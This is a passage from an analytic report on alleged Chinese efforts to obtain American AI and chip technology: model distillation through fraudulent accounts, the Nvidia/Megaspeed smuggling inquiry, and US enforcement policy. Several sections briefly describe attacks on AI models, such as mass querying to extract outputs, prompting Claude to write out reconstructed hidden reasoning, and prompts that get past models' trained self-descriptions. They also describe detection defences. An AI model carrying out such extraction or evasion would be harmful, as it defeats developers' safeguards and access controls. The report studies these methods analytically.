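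CNAS adds that some resellers' traffic runs over the networks of two state-owned carriers, China Telecom and China Unicom. This could help the security services read the traffic, but it is weak evidence that they organised it, since state-owned carriers handle most of China's internet traffic.

The PLA itself has trained AI on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber unit, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise computer code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks.

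If this counts as theft, it fits Lyons's phrase about the PLA better than anything Linwei Ding did at Google. But GPT-3.5 was cheap and widely available, and the researchers published their method, which is unusual for espionage. Reuters does not mention an American teacher model in some of its other examples, such as a paper on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so those researchers may have distilled a model of their own.

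### Beijing's replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander". After the September advisory, it said the United States was "hyping" distillation to deliberately attack China's AI industry, CNN reported. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength and told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. Chinese officials have also said that American firms do the same, and have accused the United States of AI "hegemonism".

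Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but was open to acting where it did amount to theft. It made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, according to one person familiar with the discussions. Their request suggests that the government had not been directing the collection.

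In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot, too, denied the charge, saying that its Kimi K3 model came from proprietary innovations. The agencies repeated the charge in September and listed 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly used.

### Espionage, theft or hard competition?

Espionage means obtaining secrets for a state, but the accused here are companies. They or their resellers paid for access, and the rule they most clearly broke is in a contract. The agencies wrote that the companies were violating "terms of use". Cohen complains that Washington stretches the word "theft" to cover competition. That complaint fits distillation better than it fits most of the cases Lyons cites, because manufacturers have long bought rivals' products and taken them apart.

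The best argument on the other side is that a customer who uses thousands of accounts under false identities is deceiving a seller who they know would refuse the sale. Some resellers may not have paid for their access. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen login details for OpenAI's models, although that service was meant for making fake sexual images, not for distilling models. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised access to a computer. Both are serious crimes, but neither has to involve a trade secret or a foreign government.

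Economic espionage requires a trade secret. An answer that Anthropic would sell to any customer is not secret. The full reasoning that companies hide from customers is a stronger candidate, because it is valuable and they try to protect it. However, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces a plausible reconstruction that may differ from the hidden text. Toner suggests that a company may also acquire a trade secret improperly if it recreates a competitor's training data through distillation.

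American law could support either side. In civil trade-secret claims, "improper means" include misrepresentation, which describes the false accounts, but exclude reverse engineering, which roughly describes distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* favours sanctions but calls the trade-secret status of extracted outputs a "novel question". It also quotes Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, who asked Congress in 2025 to criminalise distillation that breaks a company's terms, which suggests that existing law may not clearly cover it.

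Even if prosecutors could show that a trade secret was stolen, to prove economic espionage they would also have to show that the company intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. They did not convince the judge of this in Ding's case. On the public evidence, the campaigns are breaches of contract and probably involve fraud. Some may also be trade-secret theft, but no one has shown that they are espionage.

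The case for government action does not depend on that label. Just Security argues that, regardless of trade secret law, the United States has a security interest in keeping these abilities away from the Chinese military. It cites research that found dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both concerns apply to capable Chinese models in general, however their developers trained them.

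### The charge of double standards

American AI companies trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. When it accused the three Chinese companies five months later, much of the reaction was mockery (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, said Anthropic was guilty of stealing training data "at massive scale".

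The authors arguably had a stronger legal position than Anthropic has now. Copyright protects their books, but the US Copyright Office holds that text written by a machine without human authorship can't be copyrighted. The Chinese companies also paid something for much of what they took, whereas people who download from a pirate library pay nothing.

Just Security replies that the Chinese companies deliberately bypassed access restrictions, and that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts. The point about restrictions is weakened by the fact that the books in the pirate libraries were not free to take either. The point about lawsuits is much stronger, because the authors sued and won a settlement, while Anthropic would struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing or Shanghai. The double standard is a good reason to distrust the American companies' indignation,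 but it doesn't make using fake accounts legitimate.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

The agencies wrote in September that distillation is "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

Toner and Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, had given Congress a different assessment in April. Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was the sole or even the primary factor, and said that several others, some legitimate and some not, were at least as important. Chan (2026) testified that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain what Chinese laboratories have achieved. He gave examples of their own engineering:

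- DeepSeek designed a cheaper form of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another, and Z.AI adopted it.
- Moonshot developed another form that handles up to a million tokens while using much less memory and computing power.
- Alibaba and Moonshot have pushed hard on storing weights in less precise formats, which makes models cheaper to run.

Chan also lists smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad among the reasons Chinese laboratories have kept up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors.

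The agencies wrote five months after Toner and Chan and may have secret evidence that the two lacked. But the statements conflict less than they seem to, because a company can put distillation at the centre of its plans and still owe most of its progress to good engineers and a strong base model. Only the unnamed official's claim about the main cause contradicts Toner, and nobody has published evidence that would settle that disagreement.

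Such evidence would be very hard to produce. CNAS explains that someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also have no access to the data or the base model. Test scores are inconclusive because Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, a pattern that either distillation or a decision to concentrate on useful skills would produce.

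CNAS infers that distillation must help, since firms in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much effort on something useless. This is convincing evidence of some benefit, but little evidence of how large it is. CNAS also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 had similarly warned that too much distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

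Models' descriptions of themselves are another type of evidence. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a study, led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that used prompts to get past the self-descriptions models are trained to give. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Distillation could cause these answers, but so could ordinary training on the internet, which includes a lot of text copied from ChatGPT and Claude.

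American models are sold in most of the world, which is another reason to doubt that copying is the main cause. Developers in many countries could distil them more easily than Chinese developers can, yet few have built models as good as the best Chinese ones. Distillation probably saves a strong laboratory time and money, but it does not make a weak one competitive.

### Can a company stop it alone?

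Distillation supports Lyons's claim that companies need help better than most of the cases do. An AI developer can look for accounts that run nonstop or send thousands of near-identical prompts. But a distiller can spread its requests over several providers, so that none sees the whole campaign. For example, customers can also use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share their prompts with Anthropic. Toner testified that American companies already exchange some information about distillation, but their lawyers advise them to limit it for fear of breaking competition law. Guidance from the Justice Department could remove that obstacle.

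The three agencies recommend a more aggressive defence, in which a company that suspects distillation can vary its answers, shorten the reasoning it shows or send the customer to a weaker model without notice. If the company is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers than they paid for and might never find out. This matters particularly to startups, because Anthropic found that distillers often obtained accounts through its programmes for startups, universities and security researchers, and it has tightened its checks on all three.

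The known victims are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, and all four can afford teams to study their traffic. CNAS warns that smaller developers with specialised models may also be targets and often lack such defences. Google describes a hypothetical model for analysing financial data. A commercial competitor, whether Chinese or American, could query such a model until it had enough answers to build a substitute.

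## Nvidia, Megaspeed and the state security ministry's search for chips

A company that trains a model on another model's answers still needs chips, and since late 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the California company that dominates the market for them, faced an espionage scandal in autumn 2026. US officials said that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, had passed information to Beijing about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), while the two were having an affair. In November, New York Times reporters Buckley and Barnes made the larger allegation that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) had been running a campaign for at least two years to obtain advanced chips.

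### A team that reports to the minister

Officials from several governments told Buckley and Barnes that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had set up a working team that leads the campaign and reports directly to him. Its task is "counter-blockade" work, which means trying to overcome the export controls of the United States and its allies. The officials said the ministry helps Chinese companies buy advanced chips and smuggle them into China, and gathers intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains.

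The chip allegation is the strongest public claim of direction from the top of the MSS. It names the minister and describes a standing team and its orders. If it is true, the campaign rates as "directed". The evidence against Xu Yanjun, who tried to get GE's engine designs, was much better, but he worked for a provincial department. i-Soon's known customers were also at the provincial level or below. On distillation, American agencies alleged only that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

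The account rests on serving and former officials in Asia, Europe and the United States, all of whom spoke anonymously. The article cites no internal document, names no member of Chen's team and describes no shipment the team arranged. Nobody outside government can examine the evidence against the team. Agreement between officials from different countries may not be independent confirmation, because allied agencies share intelligence and several of the officials may have read the same report.

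### What Chen Yixin has published

Chen has raised the problem in his own articles. In 2023 he accused Western countries of using export controls to cut China off, and wrote that the country's "most significant weakness" was relying on others for some core technologies, according to South China Morning Post's *Cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure, state security chief warns*. In 2025 he described the technology contest between the major powers as "close-quarters combat".

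At the end of 2025 Chen still listed five tasks for the ministry, centred on catching spies and protecting Communist Party rule. In April 2026 he added a sixth, overcoming the "blockades" that keep China from key technologies such as AI, according to Swan, Barnes and Haberman in *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair*. He wrote that China had to solve the problem of technologies that "cannot be obtained by asking, buying or pleading".

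Since 2018, Xi Jinping has used that phrase, which sounds like an invitation to steal, to argue that China must develop core technologies itself. Chen's article also called for progress in AI research and industry. A counterintelligence service could help by protecting Chinese chip laboratories from foreign spies. The article is therefore good evidence that chips are a priority for the ministry, but it does little to show that ministry officers smuggle them.

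Two specialists read it less innocently. Alex Joske, who studies the Chinese security services, thinks Chen is telling his officers to find more ways to wage the struggle. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that anyone who assumes the ministry was not at the centre of the smuggling around Alice Huang must assume it is incompetent. He is inferring this from what a capable spy agency would do, and adds no evidence of what the ministry did. Joske works at Garnaut Global, the research firm Pottinger runs, so their opinions are not fully independent.

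Chen discussed AI again in September 2026, mainly as a danger. He warned that hostile forces could use it to spread political rumours and that foreign intelligence agencies could use it to collect Chinese trade secrets, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) adds that he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of new threats to cybersecurity. Chen evidently fears that China's adversaries will use AI for the kind of activity Lyons accuses China of.

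### The Central Science and Technology Commission

Buckley and Barnes describe the MSS's campaign as part of a wider effort that the Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates. Xi created this Communist Party body in 2023, not long after the first American ban on Nvidia's advanced chips, to make laboratories, companies and ministries work towards national priorities such as technological self-reliance. It ranks above the ministries, and its head, Ding Xuexiang, sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body.

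The commission does not publish its plans or budget. Its known work is mostly ordinary industrial policy. In May 2026, for example, Ding Xuexiang toured energy and computing sites that will be part of a national AI network. Nobody has publicly alleged that the commission ordered chip smuggling. In January Xi told the Politburo to "adopt extraordinary measures" to obtain core technologies, which an MSS officer could read as permission to smuggle or a laboratory director as a promise of more money.

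### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

The New York Times first reported on 29 October 2026 that US intelligence officials believed the Chinese government had recruited Alice Huang to spy on Jensen Huang and possibly to influence American policy, according to NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026). Alice Huang had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips.

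Jensen Huang first described the relationship as normal dealings with a customer, then admitted to an affair. He resigned on 12 November after a report of another affair, with an Nvidia executive who worked under him. The board reinstated him on 23 November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump had publicly asked for his return and had said that, according to the attorney general, the government had found nothing showing that Huang had broken the law.

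Trump's assurance covers less than it appears to, because a person can be the target of a spy without breaking any law. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also said that, by Jensen Huang's own account, federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia about the matter, according to WSVN's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*.

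### The evidence that Alice Huang worked for the MSS

People who knew of the American intelligence reports told Swan and colleagues that Alice Huang was in contact with an MSS officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, a period that overlapped with at least part of the affair. They said the United States also had evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, reportedly described Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence in a confidential memo dated 30 March 2026.

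Named officials have been more cautious. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, repeated that the department was still investigating, according to Cybernews' *Alice Huang was in contact with China's top spy agency during affair*. China called the allegation "pure fabrication". Alice Huang has not answered reporters' questions, and Jensen Huang told Congress he does not believe she was a spy.

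The Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Singapore also suspected Chinese intelligence had recruited Alice Huang. Singapore's home ministry denied that the government or its officials had ever said so, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore Rejects WSJ Report On China Ties and Alice Huang*. "No one has offered solid evidence either way, so we just don't know," Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said in the Journal's article, which Mint also ran.

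Even if the reported contacts took place, she might have been a willing agent, or a businesswoman with Chinese clients who did not dare to ignore the ministry. Joske points out that the MSS is also comfortable using people who do not know they are working for it. Intercepted messages showing what the officer asked for and how she replied would do much to settle the question, but Swan and colleagues report that the government has given Congress little of its intelligence on her. The case rates as "no link shown" on the evidence outsiders can examine, but as "directed" if the anonymous accounts are right and the officer gave her instructions.

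### Did Nvidia lose any secrets?

On 8 November, the day it announced its investigation, Nvidia's board said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised, according to Business Standard's *What Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in email as board launches probe*. Two days later, it hired outside lawyers to lead the work, according to TheWrap's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Affair Scandal*. The board's statement was therefore based on what the directors knew before any proper investigation. The investigation continued after they reinstated Huang.

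Jensen Huang denied ever giving Alice Huang "sensitive or confidential information about Nvidia or anything else" in remarks prepared for a closed House interview on 1 December, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). But he testified that he had left his phone and other devices in a room with her, Meeks told reporters. He said he had no reason to think she had done anything with them (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)).

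Inkster thinks Jensen Huang would have been a target because he was close to Trump and could influence what the United States allowed Nvidia to sell to China. A spy close to him might therefore have had little interest in chip designs. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House members that Alice Huang had asked for a job handling the company's government relations in China, according to Meeks in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). A spy might have asked for that job, but an ambitious executive with a powerful romantic partner would have had just as much reason to.

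Jensen Huang also said the government never gave him a "defensive briefing", the usual private warning to someone a foreign service may be targeting. American agencies had reportedly been monitoring Alice Huang's contacts for more than a year. This supports Lyons's claim that companies cannot defend themselves alone, since even a company as valuable as Nvidia cannot intercept a foreign spy's messages. But Nvidia did not need secret intelligence to be careful. Jensen Huang told senators he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

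### Megaspeed's purchases

Megaspeed rents out computing power, much of it to Chinese companies. It had no revenue in 2023, yet its assets grew from $33 million that year to about $3 billion in 2024. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, bought at least $4.8 billion of advanced AI equipment between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited in Journal du Net's *Ce que l'on sait de Megaspeed et sa fondatrice Alice Huang*. Alice Huang was Megaspeed's managing director for eight months in 2023. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025, but the Washington research group C4ADS says she stayed "practically in control" after giving up that job, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed investigates Alice Huang links as Jensen Huang faces Congress*.

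A company with no revenue needs outside money to spend on that scale. Alibaba is a customer and financial backer of Megaspeed. Alibaba's demand for computing power could explain much of Megaspeed's growth without help from the MSS.

Much of the business may also have been legal. American rules barred the sale of the best chips to China but allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips in data centres abroad. In November the Trump administration announced a rule to close this gap. Starting about 90 days after the announcement, overseas data centres will need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

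The inquiry is mainly about whether chips physically reached China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that an October 2025 investigation estimated that about $2 billion worth did. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips, and said in December 2025 that inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia had found no violations.

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and federal agents visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight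 months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

In late summer 2025, Nvidia's Teter phoned the Commerce official in charge of export controls to ask whether the department had been involved when Singapore stopped Alice Huang from leaving the country. In the following weeks, the department's staff learned that they needed approval before contacting Nvidia, according to anonymous sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Nobody has shown that the call caused the restriction, and the department says it follows the rules in every case. If Nvidia did slow an inquiry into its own customer, that would fit badly with Lyons's description of American firms as victims who need government help.

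On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that they had diverted any, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

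In February 2026, Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The police never investigated her for espionage. Their inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues.

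The case involves the Chinese military only as a possible user of the chips. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed, through Alibaba, might have been helping a laboratory with military links. Alibaba called any suggestion that it serves the military "groundless".

### Smuggling is not espionage

Smuggling chips is a different crime from economic espionage, which involves obtaining information that its owner wants to keep secret. When someone buys a server in Malaysia under false pretences and sends it to Shanghai, the manufacturer still gets paid and no trade secret changes hands. The buyer has lied about where the goods are going, which violates American export law rather than the Economic Espionage Act.

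Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, described two large, recent smuggling cases to the House committee on China in April. In the first, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China through a front company in South-East Asia. According to *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), the alleged scheme brought in about $2.5 billion in sales from 2024 onwards. In the other case, Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas businessman and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China and received more than $50 million from China as payment.

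Alperovitch concludes that "China is doing this" because it knows how much chips matter. But in his account of the two cases, the money comes from China and no Chinese official or agency appears. Demand from Chinese companies that can pay for chips is enough to explain what he describes, so both cases rate as "no link shown" on that evidence. His list of smuggling cases also includes Linwei Ding, whom nobody has accused of smuggling chips.

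Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people for deceiving the companies that sold them the servers. One of the accused, a Chinese citizen named Li Ming, allegedly told a supplier that the servers were for a company called Luxuriate Your Life, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The Wall Street Journal has since reported that Li helped run Megaspeed, though the charges against him do not mention it (Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*).

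Smuggling and espionage can still overlap. A trading company that moves chips learns things useful to an intelligence service, including who has stock, which suppliers ask few questions and how inspectors work. The MSS could give smugglers false papers or money in exchange for this information. The officials who spoke to Buckley and Barnes allege that one team handles both smuggling and espionage, but no smuggling prosecution in the public record confirms it.

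### Do export controls encourage theft or prevent it?

Export controls create stronger incentives for both chip smuggling and espionage. A ban raises the price Chinese buyers will pay for a chip, and the smuggler keeps the difference between that price and the price in Malaysia or Singapore. Chinese chipmakers also gain more from a stolen design or manufacturing method when their customers cannot buy the American product, and the Chinese government has more reason to want advance notice of what Washington will allow.

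Jensen Huang has long argued that the controls defeat their own purpose. In May 2025 he called them a failure that had forced Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers and led Beijing to invest heavily in its own supply chain. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in about four years, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because the controls reduce its sales, but Chinese competitors have in fact grown.

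Alperovitch replies that computing power is what limits China's AI companies, and that the controls have stopped them from catching up. He quotes DeepSeek's founder, who said the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips", and that it needed twice the computing power to get the same results. A United Nations report from July 2026, cited by Mint, found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so the controls explain only part of that gap.

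The smuggling is evidence for Alperovitch's side, since buyers wouldn't pay smugglers for chips they could order from the manufacturer. It also shows that the controls can be evaded, and Washington has kept adding rules to prevent this. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling". This is close to Lyons's position, though coming from Nvidia's chief executive it also excuses the company's own record.

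Both sides may be right, over different periods. The controls appear to have slowed Chinese AI companies since 2022 while giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market to improve in. Chinese factories can still buy much of the equipment they need. China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking machinery in 2025. The American share of those imports had fallen from 23 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent, so the United States cannot restrict this trade without its allies.

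China wanted self-reliance before the controls, however. Made in China 2025 and the alleged theft of Micron's memory technology both predate the ban on AI chips by several years. If Washington lifted the controls, the smugglers would lose their business, but Chinese chipmakers would still have good reason to want Nvidia's designs.

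## From the China Initiative to the bills of 2026: enforcement and its critics

Export controls limit what China can buy, but the United States has relied mainly on prosecutors to counter theft. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a special programme against economic espionage and trade-secret theft by or for the Chinese government. Like Lyons, the officials behind it saw the theft as a foreign state's campaign and thought prosecutions at the usual pace could not keep up with it.

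### What the China Initiative prosecuted

Some of the cases were strong. The department counted among them the prosecutions of the MSS officer Xu Yanjun and of Xiaorong You, who took secret formulas for coating food packaging. But Yang (2026) says in *Testimony of John C. Yang* that prosecutors turned over time from people acting for the Chinese government to scientists who merely had a "nexus to China". Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, testified before the House committee on China in June, alongside David Shedd.

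In 2020, Yang says, the head of the department's National Security Division directed US attorneys in all 94 districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or theft, with no apparent basis for believing that such crimes were occurring in every district. A prosecutor who found no spies could usually still look for cases at a local university. Scientists who take federal grants have to declare foreign jobs and funding, and mistakes were easy to make because the rules differed between agencies.

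MIT Technology Review reported in December 2021 that only 19 of the 77 Initiative cases it had counted, or 25 per cent, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The Act also covers ordinary trade-secret theft, so probably even fewer cases alleged theft for a government. Yang exaggerates in calling the vast majority "research integrity" cases, since the Initiative also covered hacking, smuggling and breaches of export controls.

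Of the 148 people charged, nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage, and 40 had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. The low number of convictions is weaker evidence against the Initiative than it looks, because many of the other defendants were abroad, including accused hackers whom China will not hand over.

How the cases ended is a better test of bias than the share of defendants with Chinese heritage, which could be high without bias because Chinese recruiters often look for people with family or professional ties to China. Yang cites the legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim, who studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act. Kim found that people of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants from 1996 to 2009 and 52 per cent after that. He also found that defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have all their charges dropped, or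 plead guilty only to false statements and get probation.

If prosecutors had demanded equally strong evidence against every defendant, the cases should have failed at similar rates. Cases that depend on witnesses and documents in China are harder to prove, which may explain part of the difference.

### Two professors

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the Initiative. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a post at a Beijing university to get research money from NASA, which cannot legally fund joint work with Chinese institutions. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had wrongly told the University of Tennessee that Hu had links to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA.

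In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, with leaving Chinese connections out of a grant application to the Energy Department. They dropped the case a year later, after department officials told them the application had not required him to list those connections. Prosecutors had not accused either man of stealing or passing on a secret.

Such cases predate the Initiative. In 2014 federal agents suspected Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, of spying. They asked her when she had last seen a former classmate, and she answered "I think 2011". The correct year was 2012. Prosecutors charged her with making a false statement but later dropped the whole case.

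### Why it ended, and what its defenders say

Matthew Olsen, then head of the National Security Division, ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022. He said his review had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias. But he also said that grouping the cases under China's name had fed a perception that the department applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China and viewed people with ties to the country differently. He replaced the Initiative with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, and promised closer supervision of cases about grant paperwork. Andrew Lelling, the former US attorney whose office had charged Gang Chen, had already said that parts of the programme should close because they needlessly discouraged scientific collaboration.

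Defenders of tougher enforcement reply that the espionage is real and that failed paperwork cases do not justify bringing fewer spying cases. Shedd did not defend the Initiative by name, but he told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the White House and the Justice Department should give prosecutors incentives to pursue known espionage. "This isn't about profiling; it is about the facts of that activity," he said. He argued that the party uses ethnic Chinese people for the access they may have, but that it also recruits others, including former CIA officers.

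That is a fair answer to the complaint about who the defendants were, but it doesn't adequately address how prosecutors chose them, because the 2020 order gave prosecutors an incentive to find cases.

### The effect on scientists

The best measurements suggest that many scientists became afraid. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States, carried out in the Initiative's last months. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer it.

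Researchers at Stanford University looked at actual moves and found that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after 2018. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. The rise coincided with the pandemic, stricter visa rules and generous Chinese salaries, so the Initiative explains only part of it.

Yang's own figure is weaker. He says the Initiative coincided with the United States' first two-year fall in new foreign students, but his source dates from August 2019, nine months after the launch, so most of the fall must have come before the launch.

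This kind of fear harms security as well as the people who feel it. A researcher approached by an MSS officer is the FBI's best possible witness, as the GE engineer David Zheng was against Xu, but a researcher who expects the FBI to treat him as a suspect will probably keep quiet.

Some members of Congress want the programme back. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" inside the Justice Department, but the Senate did not act on it. Legilist's *Trade secrets and economic espionage*, a list of bills before the current Congress, includes a successor, the Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act of 2025, which has not become law.

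### What Lyons asks for

Most of the ten proposals in Lyons's *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) would change what companies, investors and recruits stand to gain or lose. He thinks prosecuting individuals cannot work while those incentives stay the same, and he does not ask for the China Initiative to be revived.

Lyons's first proposal would let companies report state-sponsored theft to the Justice Department in confidence and receive a share of any fines, forfeitures and sanctions penalties. Investigators would have 12 to 18 months before the matter became public. He adapts the idea from the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered.

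However, there may be little money to share, because many Chinese companies have no assets in the United States for a court to seize, as it could from an American contractor that cheats the government. A share of Linwei Ding's fine, which was $25,000 at most, would not cover the cost of an internal investigation.

Insiders would get cash bounties or immigration benefits. This is one of his better ideas, because an employee of a front company may have seen an official's instructions, which are missing from nearly every public case. But it would also reward people for accusing their colleagues, and someone whose visa is about to expire has a strong motive to exaggerate.

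A public register at the Commerce Department would list every entity operating in the United States with material support from a "country of concern". The support could be an investment, a loan, a technology agreement or a key employee's place in a talent programme. A startup could then look up an investor before giving it access to company files.

Lyons would also make companies register if they have any "contractual, statutory, or informal obligation" to give a foreign government data or technology. China's National Intelligence Law puts every organisation under such an obligation, so this clause would cover every Chinese company with an American office. A founder searching the register would find ordinary importers listed alongside state-run funds. A real front company would not register, but prosecutors might find it easier to prove a failure to register than a theft.

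Tax credits for security spending are less contentious. Unless Congress made the credits payable in cash, they would help profitable companies more than young startups, which often owe no tax.

Federally backed insurance, modelled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, would cover thefts by "foreign state actors". A company could collect only if someone determined that a state was behind its loss. Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury secretary decides whether an attack qualifies, and for more than twenty years no secretary certified one. AMSC, Google and Apple could not have shown from the public evidence that a state was responsible for the thefts, so all three might have paid premiums and collected nothing. The reward for companies that report theft has the same flaw, because it also depends on state sponsorship.

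### How a designation would work

The most far-reaching proposal would let the government designate groups as "Foreign Economic Espionage Organizations". It targets the recruiters and funds that Lyons thinks current law cannot reach. He takes the idea from 18 U.S.C. 2339B, which makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly give material support to a designated terrorist group. Prosecutors need not connect the support to any attack.

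Lyons would make it a crime to take money from a designated organisation, rather than to give money to one. The director of national intelligence would recommend a target, such as a talent programme, an expert network, a business that also serves an intelligence purpose or an organisation involved in military-civil fusion, and the executive branch would designate it. The offence would cover pay, funding or any other material benefit received after the designation. Prosecutors would have to prove that the organisation was on the list and that the defendant knowingly took the benefit. They would not have to prove that a file was stolen, that a secret was involved or that the defendant intended to help China.

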